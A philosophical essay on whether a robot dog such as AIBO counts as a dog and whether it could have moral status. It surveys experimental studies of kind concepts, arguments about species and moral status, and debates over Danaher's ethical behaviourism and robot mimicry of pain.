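Eleonore Neufeld disputed Rose and Nichols's interpretation in *Against Teleological Essentialism* (2021). She thought that people change their minds about an animal that stops doing what its kind does because they treat the lost behavior as a symptom of a change inside it. A bee makes honey because of something inside it, so if an insect no longer makes honey, it is reasonable to suspect that it has lost what made it a bee. In the same way, a doctor who learns that a patient's rash has disappeared may conclude that the patient no longer has measles, without thinking that measles is a rash. Neufeld argued that the older view, on which people care about something like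 bee DNA, predicts the results that Rose and Nichols found.

If people use behaviour only as a clue to what is inside, a robot dog's behaviour should stop counting once they know it contains motors and a battery. If they care about purpose for its own sake, the behaviour should still count. A good test would be to describe a machine that does everything a pet dog does, say exactly what it is made of, and ask people whether it is a dog. The London students came close to taking this test, but somebody on Mars was controlling Tibby, so those who said she wasn't a cat may have thought she was a puppet.

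Neufeld's explanation seems the better one for animals because it also accounts for the sheepdog that is afraid of sheep. We know why such a dog is useless and have no reason to suspect that its insides have changed, so nobody doubts that it is a dog. With artefacts, people seem to care about use directly. Keil's coffeepot became a bird feeder, and nobody had to wonder what had happened inside it.

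### Insides and ancestors

The raccoon that looked like a skunk still had raccoon parents and, apart from the sac, raccoon insides, so the older children might have called it a raccoon for either reason. The horse with a cow's insides also had cows for parents, and a tiger from Twin Earth differs from our tigers in both insides and ancestry. People's answers to these stories show that they look beyond appearance, but not whether they care about inner nature or origin. To find out, someone would have to ask people about the swamp dog, which has a dog's insides but no parents.

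A study of water suggests that inner nature is not the only thing that matters to people. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H₂O they thought various liquids contained. Tobia and colleagues report that the average was 91% for tea and 83% for salt water, although we call salt water "water" but don't call tea "water". So people don't just apply the word to whatever they think contains the most H₂O. Braisby and colleagues report that Malt attributed this to social and historical influences on how we use the word. The history of a cup of tea seems relevant, since somebody made it to be tea.

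But this is only distantly related to ancestry, and it concerns a liquid. The experiments neither support the lineage view nor count against it as an account of what the ordinary word "dog" means.

### From invented animals to real robots

In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) object to most of this work. They argue that being able to use a word doesn't make us good judges of what it refers to, just as being able to ride a bicycle doesn't make us good at explaining how it stays up. They would rather listen to people using the word. Asking people whether a sentence is true comes closer to this than asking what a word refers to, but the researcher still supplies the sentence.

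Devitt and Porter told 80 people about the catoblepas, which researchers in the Middle Ages described as a sort of bull with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal has ever existed, but in the story the researchers had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. Devitt and Porter then asked what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 usable answers, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 said or implied that they never existed.

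Devitt and Porter had hoped to show that Kripke and Putnam were right after all, so they then asked people whether particular statements were true. In one group, 89% agreed that catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described. In another, 82.5% agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. When 62 people judged both statements, 31 contradicted themselves, nearly always by agreeing with both.

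Devitt and Porter concluded that no single theory fits all words for natural kinds, and that some may depend on descriptions, some on samples, and some on both. They also concluded that experiments like theirs are faulty, because people who contradict themselves so often haven't mastered the word, which is unsurprising if they had learned it two minutes earlier. They blame far-fetched stories too, and that criticism applies to robots controlled from Mars. But their own experiment used both a new word and an odd story, so it doesn't separate the two faults. The London students had all known the word "cat" since infancy, and many of them contradicted themselves too.

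AIBO is a better test case because it involves both a familiar word and a real machine. For *Hardware Companions?* (2003), Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman collected 6,438 messages about AIBO from online forums. The members had written them without prompting from researchers, which is the kind of evidence Devitt and Porter would later want. Three quarters of the members wrote about AIBO as a piece of technology, but about half also described it as in some way lifelike, and around 60% wrote as if it had mental states. Only 12% wrote anything to suggest that it had moral standing, for example that it deserved respect.

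Sparrow thought that anyone who drew much comfort from an AIBO would have to be deluded about it, but many of these members could discuss its batteries one day and its moods the next. This looks like the inconsistency of the London students, except that here it did no harm. An owner who writes "He's in a bad mood today" needn't think her robot has moods, any more than a sailor who calls his boat "she" thinks it is female. The forums are therefore better evidence of how owners talk than of what they believe. The members were also enthusiasts who had paid a lot for a robot, and other people may talk about AIBO differently.

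### Children with AIBO

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn and colleagues (2006) invited 80 children to play with an AIBO and a stuffed dog, and asked each child questions about both. Half the children were about three or four years old, and half were about five or six.

The children gave similar answers about AIBO and the stuffed dog but treated them differently. They were more often wary of AIBO and more often tried to get a response from it, as one might by holding out a ball and waiting. They were rougher with the stuffed dog and more often moved it about as if it were alive.

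The children said similar things about AIBO and a cloth toy, so their saying that AIBO could feel doesn't show that they took it for an animal. Four-year-olds are very good at pretending, and their answers may have been part of the game. Their behaviour is harder to explain as pretending, since a child who flinches when a robot moves usually isn't pretending. But flinching shows only that she didn't know what the robot would do next. AIBO walks by itself, whereas a child has to make a stuffed dog walk, and that may be enough to explain why the children moved the stuffed dog themselves but waited for AIBO to act.

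A living dog is a more demanding comparison than a stuffed one. In *Children's Behavior toward and Understanding of Robotic and Living Dogs* (Gail Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009), 72 children aged 7 to 15 played with an AIBO and with a friendly Australian shepherd. The children spent more time close to the living dog and touched it more. They were also more likely to say that it had a body like an animal's, mental states and moral standing, and that it could be a companion. But they gave AIBO commands just as often, and more than 60% said that AIBO, too, had mental states, could be a companion and had moral standing. These children were old enough to know that a robot isn't an animal, so their answers are harder to explain as pretence.

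Melson, Kahn and their colleagues suggest that machines like AIBO may belong to a new category, neither living thing nor ordinary artefact. When we ask a child whether AIBO is alive, we assume that it must be one or the other, which may be wrong.

This would explain why children treat AIBO as an animal in some ways and not in others, but so would Tobia and colleagues' explanation. Children may apply two familiar standards to AIBO, one for how a thing behaves and one for what it is, and find that it meets only the first. Or they may have only the old categories but be willing to say that some artefacts want or know things. Adults say that a chess computer wants to win the queen, and nobody has proposed a new category for chess computers. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether children treat different robots alike, and whether they expect what they learn about one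 robot to be true of others.

Even if there is such a category, it doesn't support calling AIBO a dog, because the proposal is that children see AIBO as something other than an animal, and the dogs they know are animals. Both studies are also from the 2000s. Children who have since grown up with machines that answer their questions may be harder to impress, or they may find it more natural for a machine to have a mind.

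### Silicon, steel and pain

People may attribute some mental states to a robot but not others. For *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot to people with no training in philosophy. Most were willing to say that it saw red, but not that it felt pain. So a child who says that AIBO has mental states may mean that it can see the ball and wants to chase it. We can't tell from this whether she thinks falling down the stairs hurts it.

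AIBO does much less than a dog, which might be why some people doubt that it has feelings. Brian McLaughlin and David Rose removed this difference in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*. They asked people about imaginary robots of silicon and steel that were disposed to behave exactly like certain familiar living beings. The silicon dog is a robot of this sort. Most people denied that the robots would have the sensations they ascribed to the living beings.

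McLaughlin and Rose examined whether people accept a view they call nomological behaviourism. On this view, the laws of nature guarantee that any two things disposed to behave in the same way have the same conscious experiences. Those who expect conscious robots soon often rely on it, but McLaughlin and Rose found that most ordinary people reject it and think that what a thing is made of matters even when its behaviour is perfect.

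These people may be wrong. Few of them can have had any evidence about whether silicon can support sensations, since nobody has met a robot that behaved exactly like an animal. They may doubt that it can only because everything they know to feel pain is made of flesh. In the seventeenth century, some followers of Descartes held that animals were machines and felt nothing. If someone had surveyed them, nearly all would have said that a dog can't feel a kick, but their answers would have been no evidence that it couldn't.

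## Does belonging to a kind give a being moral status?

The followers of Descartes could tell which animals were dogs as well as anyone. The mistake that mattered to the dogs was their belief that a dog cannot feel a kick.

The argument for treating a robot dog like a dog works only if we owe a dog something simply for being a dog. But perhaps we owe dogs what we do only because they can suffer and enjoy themselves. If so, whether a robot counts as a dog makes no difference to what we owe it.

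Some philosophers think a being's kind matters in itself. They mostly had humans in mind, and one wanted to explain why we may do things to dogs that we may not do to people.

### The argument from disabled humans

In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, the philosopher Carl Cohen (1986) argues that animals have no rights. He takes a right to be a claim that one party may exercise against another, and he thinks such claims make sense only among beings who can grasp a moral rule and hold themselves to it. Dogs can't do this, but neither can a woman in a coma, and Cohen doesn't want to say that she has no rights. He replies that "the issue is one of kind." In his view, humans are of a kind that can give or refuse consent, and the woman still belongs to that kind, so her rights don't depend on her own capacity for moral judgement.

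The view that a being's kind counts toward its moral status, along with its own capacities, is appealing because it reconciles two common beliefs. Nearly everyone believes it would be wrong to experiment on a profoundly disabled child, even if some dogs understand more than she does. Many of the same people accept experiments on dogs. It would be hard to defend both beliefs together if only a being's own capacities counted.

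Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and philosopher, develops the idea in his chapter of the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008). He distinguishes the value people attribute to things, such as money and technology, from intrinsic value, which a thing has because of the kind of thing it is. In his account, intrinsic dignity belongs to every member of any natural kind that is capable, as a kind, of language, reason, love, free will and several other things. A particular member need not have these capacities. He points out that we define a banana as a yellow fruit, but the green, spotted and black ones in the supermarket are bananas too. Similarly, a doctor has to recognise a comatose patient as a human being before she can count the lack of consciousness as an illness. Sulmasy calls his view anti-speciesist, since angels or extraterrestrials would have the same dignity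 if their kind had the same capacities.

Patrick Lee and Robert George, writing in the same volume, hold that every human being has a natural capacity for thought and free choice. On their version, the disabled child has the capacity herself, even if she can never use it.

A different defence compares humankind to a family. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that if a being has human parents, other humans have a strong reason to give it the same status as themselves. McMahan (2005) reports in *Our Fellow Creatures* that the English philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar view in a lecture shortly before his death in 2003. Williams called this partiality "the human prejudice" and did not think we should be ashamed of it. On this view, we can put humans first without showing that they are more valuable than dogs from a neutral standpoint, just as a father can put his daughter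 first without showing that she is more valuable than other children.

Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, looks for a feature of the individual that could explain why kind seems to matter. His proposal, as McMahan describes it in *On 'Modal Personism'*, defines a person as a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. The disabled child is not a person in this sense, but she could have been one if her brain had developed normally, whereas a dog's genes ruled that out from the start. Kagan suggests that the child's interests therefore count for more than those of a dog with similar abilities. He calls the view modal personism because it considers what was possible for her as well as what is actual.

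### Judging individuals one by one

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer compares discounting animals' interests merely because they aren't human to the biases behind racism and sexism. He thinks we should give equal consideration to interests, whoever has them. Cohen finds the comparison offensive. He says no morally relevant difference separates the races, but the differences between humans and dogs are enormous, because humans reflect on what is right and can act against their own interests. This reply is fair for most humans, but the disabled child can't do these things either, so to protect her Cohen has to return to what other humans can do.

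James Rachels, an American philosopher, called the opposing view moral individualism. On this view, we should decide how to treat an individual based on its own characteristics, not the groups it belongs to. McMahan shares the view, with an exception for some personal relationships, and explains well what is wrong with arguments like Cohen's. These arguments take a feature that is typical of humans, such as reason, and credit it to the "nature" of all humans, including those who lack it. But if someone can be human without being able to reason, then reason isn't part of what makes her human, and it is unclear why she should get credit for it. Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, says that Cohen's main premise seems to imply that a student could fail every test and still pass the class because her classmates are passing.

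The argument seems attractive partly because we meet it in cases where it raises someone's status. McMahan imagines a case where it lowers someone's status. Suppose all humans are born sinful and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God accidentally made one woman without sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If the nature of her kind determined what she deserved, she would deserve Hell too. Most of us would expect a just God to check whether she was actually sinful.

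The comparison with a family avoids this objection because it doesn't attribute to anyone features she lacks. But it gives reasons only to members of the family. McMahan points out that Martians who could tell right from wrong would have no such reason to put a disabled human before a dog, except out of respect for the people who loved her. He also doubts that merely belonging to the same species is much like being somebody's parent. It seems to him more like belonging to the same race, which is also biological and which most of us think is a bad reason for favouring anyone.

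The family defence has the odd result that if being related to dogs gives anyone a special reason to care about them, it gives that reason to other dogs, which can't act on moral reasons.

A shared life is a more promising kind of relation. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall thinks that we see other humans as fellow creatures because they share a form of life with language and culture, or would share it but for some misfortune. McMahan replies that some dogs take a larger part in our lives than some humans can. He quotes George Pitcher's memoir of two strays, Lupa and Remus, whom Pitcher and his partner took in and came to think of as their "surrogate children". But those dogs had their place in the household because of affection on both sides, not because of their species. A robot capable of affection could have such a place without being a dog.

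It is hard to settle whom Kagan's proposal should cover. As he defines it, modal personhood belongs only to those who could have been persons but no longer can, which leaves out a healthy newborn. McMahan sees no reason why lost potential should count for more than potential a being still has. But if we include the newborn, we may have to include dogs as well. Suppose scientists could give a dog genes that made its brain grow until, after several years, it was a person. Dogs would then also have the potential to become persons, and the difference Kagan wanted to explain would disappear. The problem might be more pressing for a robot dog, if its maker could turn it into a person with an update. Kagan hoped to find a justification that would "go beyond the mere appeal to brute intuition", as quoted in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*.

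None of this resolves the case of the disabled child. McMahan accepts that if we may kill an animal to save several people, then we may also kill a human with no greater capacities or potential, unless personal relationships give us a reason not to. He knows that almost everyone rejects this conclusion, and Sulmasy would say that any view that implies it is false. Another way to be consistent is to treat animals much better, which is what Singer and Rachels mainly wanted.

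This is a real problem for moral individualism, but it matters less for dogs than for humans. The two sides disagree about whether we owe the disabled child more than we owe a dog with similar capacities, but they can agree that hurting either is wrong because both can feel pain. We can therefore work out whether a robot has a dog's claim not to be hurt without knowing whether humans have a further claim.

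### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, give an argument that begins from the same thought as Rachels's. By an AI they mean an artificial being with a human's powers of reasoning and a human's capacity for joy and suffering. Their argument is roughly this:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
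2. There could be AIs that don't differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. So there could be AIs that deserve a similar degree of moral consideration to human beings.

They mention a weaker version about mammals, and we can put "dogs" in place of "human beings" just as easily.

Cohen could accept the first premise and say that being human is itself a relevant difference. To rule this out, Schwitzgebel and Garza add a "psycho-social" view, on which only psychological properties, such as the capacity for pain, and social ones, such as being somebody's child, bear directly on moral status. What a being is made of matters only if it affects these properties.

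The second premise is only that such AIs are possible. It doesn't imply that AIBO has moral status, or even that a silicon machine could. Schwitzgebel and Garza don't use "artificial" to mean programmed or made of silicon, so in the version about dogs, the dog built from cells might be enough to make the premise true. Extending the conclusion to the silicon dog requires the stronger claim that silicon can support pain, which most of the people McLaughlin and Rose asked would have denied. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply only to people who think no artificial being could be conscious. They note that even John Searle, a famous critic of claims that computers can understand language, saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't.

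Their second argument bears on Rex, the spaniel whose parts a surgeon replaces. Replacing a small part of a being with an artificial one doesn't change the being's rights if the new part contributes exactly what the old one did to the being's psychology and leaves its relationships unchanged. By repeating the operation, we could get a wholly artificial being with the same rights. It was hard to say whether the finished Rex was a dog, but if his new parts preserve his capacity for pain, his owner knows that she still mustn't kick him. A sceptic about silicon doubts that they could preserve it.

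Schwitzgebel and Garza then answer several objections to their second premise. According to one, AIs would always be outsiders, and since we owe most to our families, less to our neighbours and still less to distant strangers, perhaps we owe nothing to beings outside our species. They reply by imagining a society in which some people have artificial brains and nobody knows it, including them. It would be cruel to demote these people when the truth came out. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls the objection "noxious bigotry". The objection is even weaker for robot dogs, because real dogs are already outside our species and few people think we owe them nothing.

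Another objection is that AIs would be replaceable. If an owner has a backup of her robot dog, destroying the robot might seem no worse than deleting one of two copies of a photograph. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that some AIs could be as fragile and as hard to copy as we are. They admit that copying might make a moral difference for AIs that are easier to copy. If a being splits into five and one dies ten minutes later, this seems less of a tragedy than the death of a being that never split. But if kicking a robot dog hurts it, it has still suffered even if its owner later restores it from a backup.

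The last objection is that an AI would owe its existence to its maker. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After two years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The boy wouldn't have existed without his parents, but that makes them more responsible for him. For the same reason, Schwitzgebel and Garza think we would owe more to the AIs we made than to human strangers.

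Schwitzgebel and Garza are less sure about animals. A rancher might argue that a steer has no complaint if it lived happily and existed only because he planned to eat it, and they don't know how far this argument works. A robot with a dog's mind would be more like the steer than like the boy. But the rancher's argument depends on the steer having had a good life. At most it excuses a painless death, so a breeder who beat his puppies couldn't defend himself by saying that he had arranged for them to be born.

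### A dog that feels nothing and a robot that suffers

Nearly all real dogs can suffer, and there is no good evidence that any robot can, so everyday examples don't show whether moral status depends on being a dog or on being able to suffer. Two imaginary cases separate the two properties.

A spaniel gives birth to a puppy that never develops the parts of the brain that experience requires. It breathes, swallows and pulls its paw away when someone pinches it, but it feels nothing and never will. It has dogs for parents and a living dog's body, so it is a dog. The other case is a warehouse robot on wheels, which looks like no animal and does nothing that dogs do for people. It is not a dog by any criterion, but it can suffer as much as a dog can. (How anyone would find this out is a separate problem, which the philosopher John Danaher would solve by looking at its behaviour.)

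The table applies each view to the two cases. Most of these philosophers wrote about humans, so some verdicts go beyond what they said.

| View | The puppy that feels nothing | The robot that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | It has no rights, and the duty to be humane is owed to sentient creatures | It has no rights, but we should treat it humanely |
| Sulmasy | It has the value of its natural kind, though not dignity | It seems to have only the value people attribute to it |
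| Williams | It has no special claim on us, because it isn't human | The same |
| Kagan | It gets no extra weight, because it could not have been a person | Its suffering counts, but for less than a person's |
| Singer, Rachels, McMahan | We owe it nothing for its own sake | Its suffering counts as much as a dog's |
| Schwitzgebel and Garza | It might have a claim through its place in a family | Its suffering counts as much as a dog's, if their relationships are alike |

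On Kagan's view, unrealised capacities can raise a being's moral status only if its actual capacities already give it some. The puppy's actual capacities give it none, so it gains no status from the fact that it could have felt pain if its brain had developed normally.

Sulmasy's verdict on the robot is the hardest to accept. He could avoid it by allowing that robots which suffer form a natural kind. But it is unclear why we would have to settle that before deciding whether to stop hurting one, or which kind would count. The robot also belongs to the kind "robot", whose typical members weld cars or vacuum floors and feel nothing. If typical members set the status of the rest, this robot has no moral claim on us, however much it suffers. This is the same mistake as in McMahan's story of the sinless woman, but the result is worse because the robot itself has the feature that matters.

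The puppy's case is less clear. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown uses Stephen Puryear's distinction between what matters *for* a thing and what matters *to* it. Harvesting wheat may matter for the wheat, since it stops the plant from doing what wheat does, but it doesn't matter to the wheat. In the same way, going without food matters for the puppy, which will die, but not to it. Most of us would still be appalled to see somebody use the puppy as a football. That might be because its owners love it, or because we are right to object to wanton destruction, as McKeown suggests we might be in the case of an ancient tree. Neither reason depends on the puppy being a dog. Schwitzgebel and Garza leave open that facts about what a being would have felt could matter, so their view doesn't rule out moral status for the puppy.

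So the robot case supports a firmer conclusion than the puppy case. A being needn't be a dog to have a dog's claim not to be hurt. It is less clear whether being a dog is ever enough for some weaker claim, but the argument for that looks weak once we set aside the owners' interests and the general wrong of wrecking things.

### What suits a dog

A dog's owner still needs to know that it is a dog, because chocolate, a treat for a child, is poisonous to dogs. Knowing a being's kind can help us work out what concern for it requires, which is a separate question from whether we owe it any concern for its own sake.

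A being's kind is much more likely to matter for the second question. Cohen says his dog has no right to daily exercise or veterinary care, but that he has an obligation to provide both. Sulmasy thinks we respect a living thing by helping it flourish as the kind of thing it is, so we water a rosemary bush and teach a child to read. A dog needs walks, company and suitable food. A silicon dog that could suffer would have the same claim not to be hurt, but its owner would have to keep it charged and dry instead of feeding it.

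McKeown makes a similar division for artificial beings. He thinks that having a mind gives a being moral status, but that we can't work out what we owe it without considering its body, which shapes what it can do and what it wants. Shackling a prisoner to a wall is wrong partly because he can't do anything that requires moving about, and chaining up a spaniel all day is wrong for a similar reason. Bolting a robot to the floor might not be wrong if it had no wish to go anywhere.

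A being's kind is often only evidence of what is good for it. Dogs generally like company, so a new owner can reasonably assume that hers will. But if her dog turns out to be terrified of other dogs, she shouldn't keep taking it to the park just because dogs are generally sociable.

Kind might also set the standard for how well a being is doing. A spaniel born without a sense of smell seems unlucky in a way that a robot without one does not, and the obvious explanation is that dogs are supposed to be able to smell. McMahan notes that most people judge how well disabled humans are doing by what is normal for their species. He would rather judge each individual by the range of well-being that its own nature allows, and by that standard the spaniel may be doing as well as it can. The choice of standard might affect whether an operation on the spaniel's nose counts as repairing a loss or as giving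 it something extra. On either view, though, the operation is for the spaniel's sake only because the spaniel could enjoy what it smelled. The puppy that feels nothing falls even further short of what is normal for dogs, but it would not benefit from a working nose.

Engineers could give a robot almost any set of wants. Whether they may choose wants that best suit its buyer is a question about making things for a purpose. But suppose they copied a spaniel's mind so closely that the robot longed to run and was miserable indoors. Its owner would owe it walks, whether or not it was a dog.

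## Can a robot dog's behaviour show that it has moral status?

A robot that could suffer as much as a dog would have the same claim not to be hurt, but someone would first have to find out that it could suffer. When a spaniel yelps and limps, its owner concludes that its paw hurts, though she can't feel its pain. If a robot yelps and limps in the same way, it can seem unfair to ask for more evidence of its pain than of the spaniel's.

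### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2019), turns this thought into an argument:

1. If a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a being that, as most people agree, has significant moral status, then it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly performatively equivalent to such beings.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

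A robot is performatively equivalent to a dog if it consistently behaves as a dog does. Danaher requires only rough equivalence, because even two people with the same moral status never behave exactly alike, so the robot has to show only most of the relevant behaviour in similar circumstances. On this view, we would then owe it whatever we owe a dog, which might include not damaging it, erasing its memories or switching it off without a strong reason.

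Danaher calls the theory behind the first premise ethical behaviourism. He thinks behaviour is enough evidence of sentience, and for practical purposes the only evidence we have. Even brain scans depend on it, because neuroscientists find out which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in the scanner what they feel. This differs from the behaviourism of philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle, who thought that talk about mental states was shorthand for talk about behaviour, so that a dog's pain is nothing more than yelping, flinching and the like. Danaher allows that sentience is more than behaviour, and that a dog may have moral status because it is sentient.

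He also states a comparative principle. If X behaves in roughly the same ways as Y, and we take that behaviour to justify our duties to Y, then we must either accept the same duties to X or reconsider whether the behaviour justifies our duties to Y. Someone who thinks yelping isn't enough can take the second option, but they must then name some other behaviour that shows a spaniel is in pain, and a better robot could behave that way too.

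Philosophers sometimes imagine a zombie that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Danaher says we should treat it as we treat anyone else. If someone objects that we might know it is a zombie, he replies that no evidence would be strong enough to outweigh its behaviour.

People can still fake pain on this view. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining about a sore leg. If you see him running up and down the street the next day, you can conclude that he was faking. You learn this from more of his behaviour, not by discovering a hidden essence. Danaher thinks we should test robots the same way, so a robot dog that yelped only in front of customers would fail.

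### The spouse from Andromeda

One objection is that robots are made of the wrong materials. Danaher asks us to imagine learning that our spouse of twenty years, who is as loving and supportive as ever, is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with an entirely silicon-based body. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to decide that the spouse no longer mattered. In a second case, doctors gradually replace a spouse's biological parts with technological parts that do the same work, much as the surgeon did with Rex. The spouse seems the same after every operation, and Danaher sees no point at which they should lose their moral status. He concludes that a biological body isn't necessary for moral status, though it might be another sufficient ground for it.

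Another objection is about origin. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues that as long as we can explain a robot's behaviour by its programming, we have no good reason to think the behaviour expresses anything. Danaher answers that the difference in origin is smaller than it looks. People design animals by selective breeding and may soon design children by editing genes. A child designed this way would have the same moral status as any other. Engineers sometimes imitate evolution when they design machines, and it would be strange if that alone gave a machine a status it would otherwise lack. Danaher also denies that being built for a purpose or owned by somebody would deprive a robot of moral status.

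The example of the child is a good answer to the claim that nothing designed can have moral status. But Hauskeller's point was about what a robot's behaviour is evidence of. A baby whose parents chose her genes would cry for the same reasons as other babies, not because her parents had programmed her to cry so that people would think she was hungry.

### The step through sentience

In *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, Smids (2020) accepts that we can't observe sentience directly, but denies that behaviour is the only evidence for it. He first asks what kind of inference leads from a robot's behaviour to its moral status.

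Danaher's argument might be an argument from analogy, in which a robot that behaves like a dog probably has moral status because a dog does. Smids points out that an analogy gives only moderate support to its conclusion, while Danaher claims much more. Smids also gives a counterexample in which we have decided that a robot dog has moral status, and a second robot animal has the same processing capacities. Its designers have made it look for food like a hamster, roar like a lion when hit, wag its tail like a dog when spoken to kindly, and then spin round like a cat. No animal behaves like this, so there is nothing to compare the second robot with. But if the robot dog has moral status, the second robot must have it too, because it has the same capacities.

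So likeness to a dog was never what counted. We think that hamsters, lions and dogs are all sentient, although they behave very differently, because sentience is the best explanation of what each of them does. Smids thinks Danaher's theory is strongest if it relies on the same kind of inference:

1. The animal screams and shrinks away when someone kicks it, and avoids that person afterwards.
2. The best explanation is that it feels pain.
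3. A being that can feel pain has moral status.
4. So the animal has moral status.

Behaviour can be evidence of moral status only by being evidence of a property such as sentience, because having moral status doesn't explain why anything screams. So Danaher can't remain neutral, as he had hoped to, about which property gives a being moral status. For example, he says that a robot needn't sweat to match a human adult, because cognitive behaviour is what matters. That is reasonable if sophisticated thinking gives humans their moral status. But without some such assumption, we couldn't say why conversation is relevant and sweating isn't.

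### A kicked robot dog

If we are looking for the best explanation, we should consider everything that bears on it. Smids describes a robot dog that walks like a dog, wags its tail when its owner comes home, and screams and runs away if someone kicks it. He compares two explanations of the scream:

- (a) The robot screams because it feels pain.
- (b) The robot screams because its designers made it simulate a dog's reaction to being kicked.

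He thinks (b) is by far the better explanation. Nobody has any idea how to build a robot that feels pain, and even if engineers knew how, adding pain would complicate the design without improving the robot's behaviour. They can give a robot the scream without the pain that accompanies it in a real dog. Similarly, smoke over a forest is good evidence of a fire, but smoke that looks the same on a stage with a smoke machine isn't.

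The robot has no nerves or brain, which makes (a) even less likely. A dog's brain, by contrast, resembles ours because dogs and humans have common ancestors, and we know from our own case that such a brain can produce pain. Smids grants that a robot dog could conceivably feel pain, but nothing we know about the robot makes this plausible.

Inner nature and origin therefore matter for moral status, though not in the way Danaher rejected. A being can have moral status without a dog's body or parents, but having them is excellent evidence that it can feel. Smids mentions robots that the engineer Kevin Warwick controlled with networks of living nerve cells grown from a rat foetus. Warwick wondered whether a large enough network might be conscious. Such a robot might give us more reason than AIBO does to wonder whether it feels anything, even if it behaves much less like a dog.

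Danaher could reply that he already counts brain activity as behaviour, since scanners can record it. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, examines the implications of this reply using the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a creature called Blockhead. Blockhead has a chip that lists everything that could happen to a certain woman and what she would do in each case. It looks up its responses in this list, so it behaves just as she would. Köhler thinks it is obvious that if a boulder were about to crush either the woman or Blockhead, we should save the woman. A Blockhead spaniel would similarly yelp when kicked because its chip lists yelping as the response to a kick.

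Danaher can avoid this difficulty by counting brain activity as behaviour, because nothing in Blockhead works like the woman's brain. But the revised theory then gives moral status to exactly those beings that have minds according to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how inner states interact with one another and with inputs and outputs. Functionalism has a difficult case of its own. Suppose everyone on Earth plays the part of one nerve cell, phoning other people according to a list of instructions, and together they control a robot body. Functionalists have to say that this system has a mind. Köhler argues that, whether or not we agree with them, our view of the system's moral status tends to follow our view of whether it has a mind. If so, ethical behaviourism doesn't let us avoid the question of which things have minds.

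Danaher also says that ethical behaviourism respects how we recognise moral status in everyday life. Smids replies that people who respond warmly to an AIBO usually know that it has no feelings, so they aren't going by its behaviour alone. He admits that behaviour is all we need to recognise moral status in humans, because in practice whatever behaves like a human is one. That would change if androids became hard to tell from people, which he takes as a reason to be careful about building them.

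### Two lobsters

How a body works inside affects how strongly its behaviour suggests sentience. This is easiest to see when we are also unsure whether the animal is sentient. Smids borrows the philosopher Jeff Sebo's comparison between a lobster and a robot lobster that functions identically. We may doubt that either is sentient, but we should be more confident that the real lobster is, because it shares ancestors with us and its body works in some of the same ways.

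If the evidence only makes sentience more or less likely, we also need to know what to do when we are unsure. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, considers three principles. We could treat doubtful beings as if they weren't sentient, treat them as if they were, or give them a weight that depends on the odds:

weight = probability that the being is sentient × its moral value if it is.

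Sebo finds the first principle the least plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that a lobster has a 30% chance of being sentient, the robot lobster has a 1% chance, and the two would matter equally if sentient. The third principle then gives the lobster thirty times as much weight as the robot, but it still gives the robot some. So even if Smids's argument succeeds completely, a robot dog could still have a small claim on us.

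Most people seem to set a higher bar. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how confident they would need to be that an AI system had experiences before giving it any moral consideration. Both groups' answers averaged about 60%. That threshold is hard to justify as a general rule, because nobody would think it all right to drive over a tent if there were a 40% chance that someone was asleep inside.

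### Behaviour that nobody scripted

Smids's explanation (b) works best when an engineer wrote a rule that triggers the scream. AIBO's wagging tail is such a case, because its makers gave it states that they presented as emotions, and ways of expressing them. But engineers now often let a machine learn its behaviour, and Danaher noted that such machines may not serve any end that is easy to interpret. If nobody wrote a rule for the scream, it is less clear that the designers' intentions explain it.

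Whether explanation (b) becomes weaker depends on what the machine learned from. Suppose a robot dog learns its behaviour, including screaming, by copying the dogs in thousands of videos. Its engineers never decided that it should scream, but explanation (b) needs only a small change: the robot screams because its training made it reproduce what dogs do.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain more exactly what is wrong with trusting such a scream. A harmless gopher snake shakes its tail in dry brush and sounds like a rattlesnake. The gopher snake is the mimic, the rattlesnake is the model and a predator is the receiver. Schwitzgebel and Pober define mimicry as follows:

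- The model has an observable feature S1, which normally indicates a further feature F. The rattle indicates venom.
- The mimic has an observable feature S2 that resembles S1.
- The best explanation of S2 is how a receiver who treats S1 as a sign of F will react to the resemblance. It is not that the mimic has F.

For the robot trained on videos, S1 is a dog's scream, F is pain, S2 is the robot's scream, and the receiver is the robot's owner. A cloud that happens to look like a dog isn't a mimic, because how we see it doesn't explain why it has that shape.

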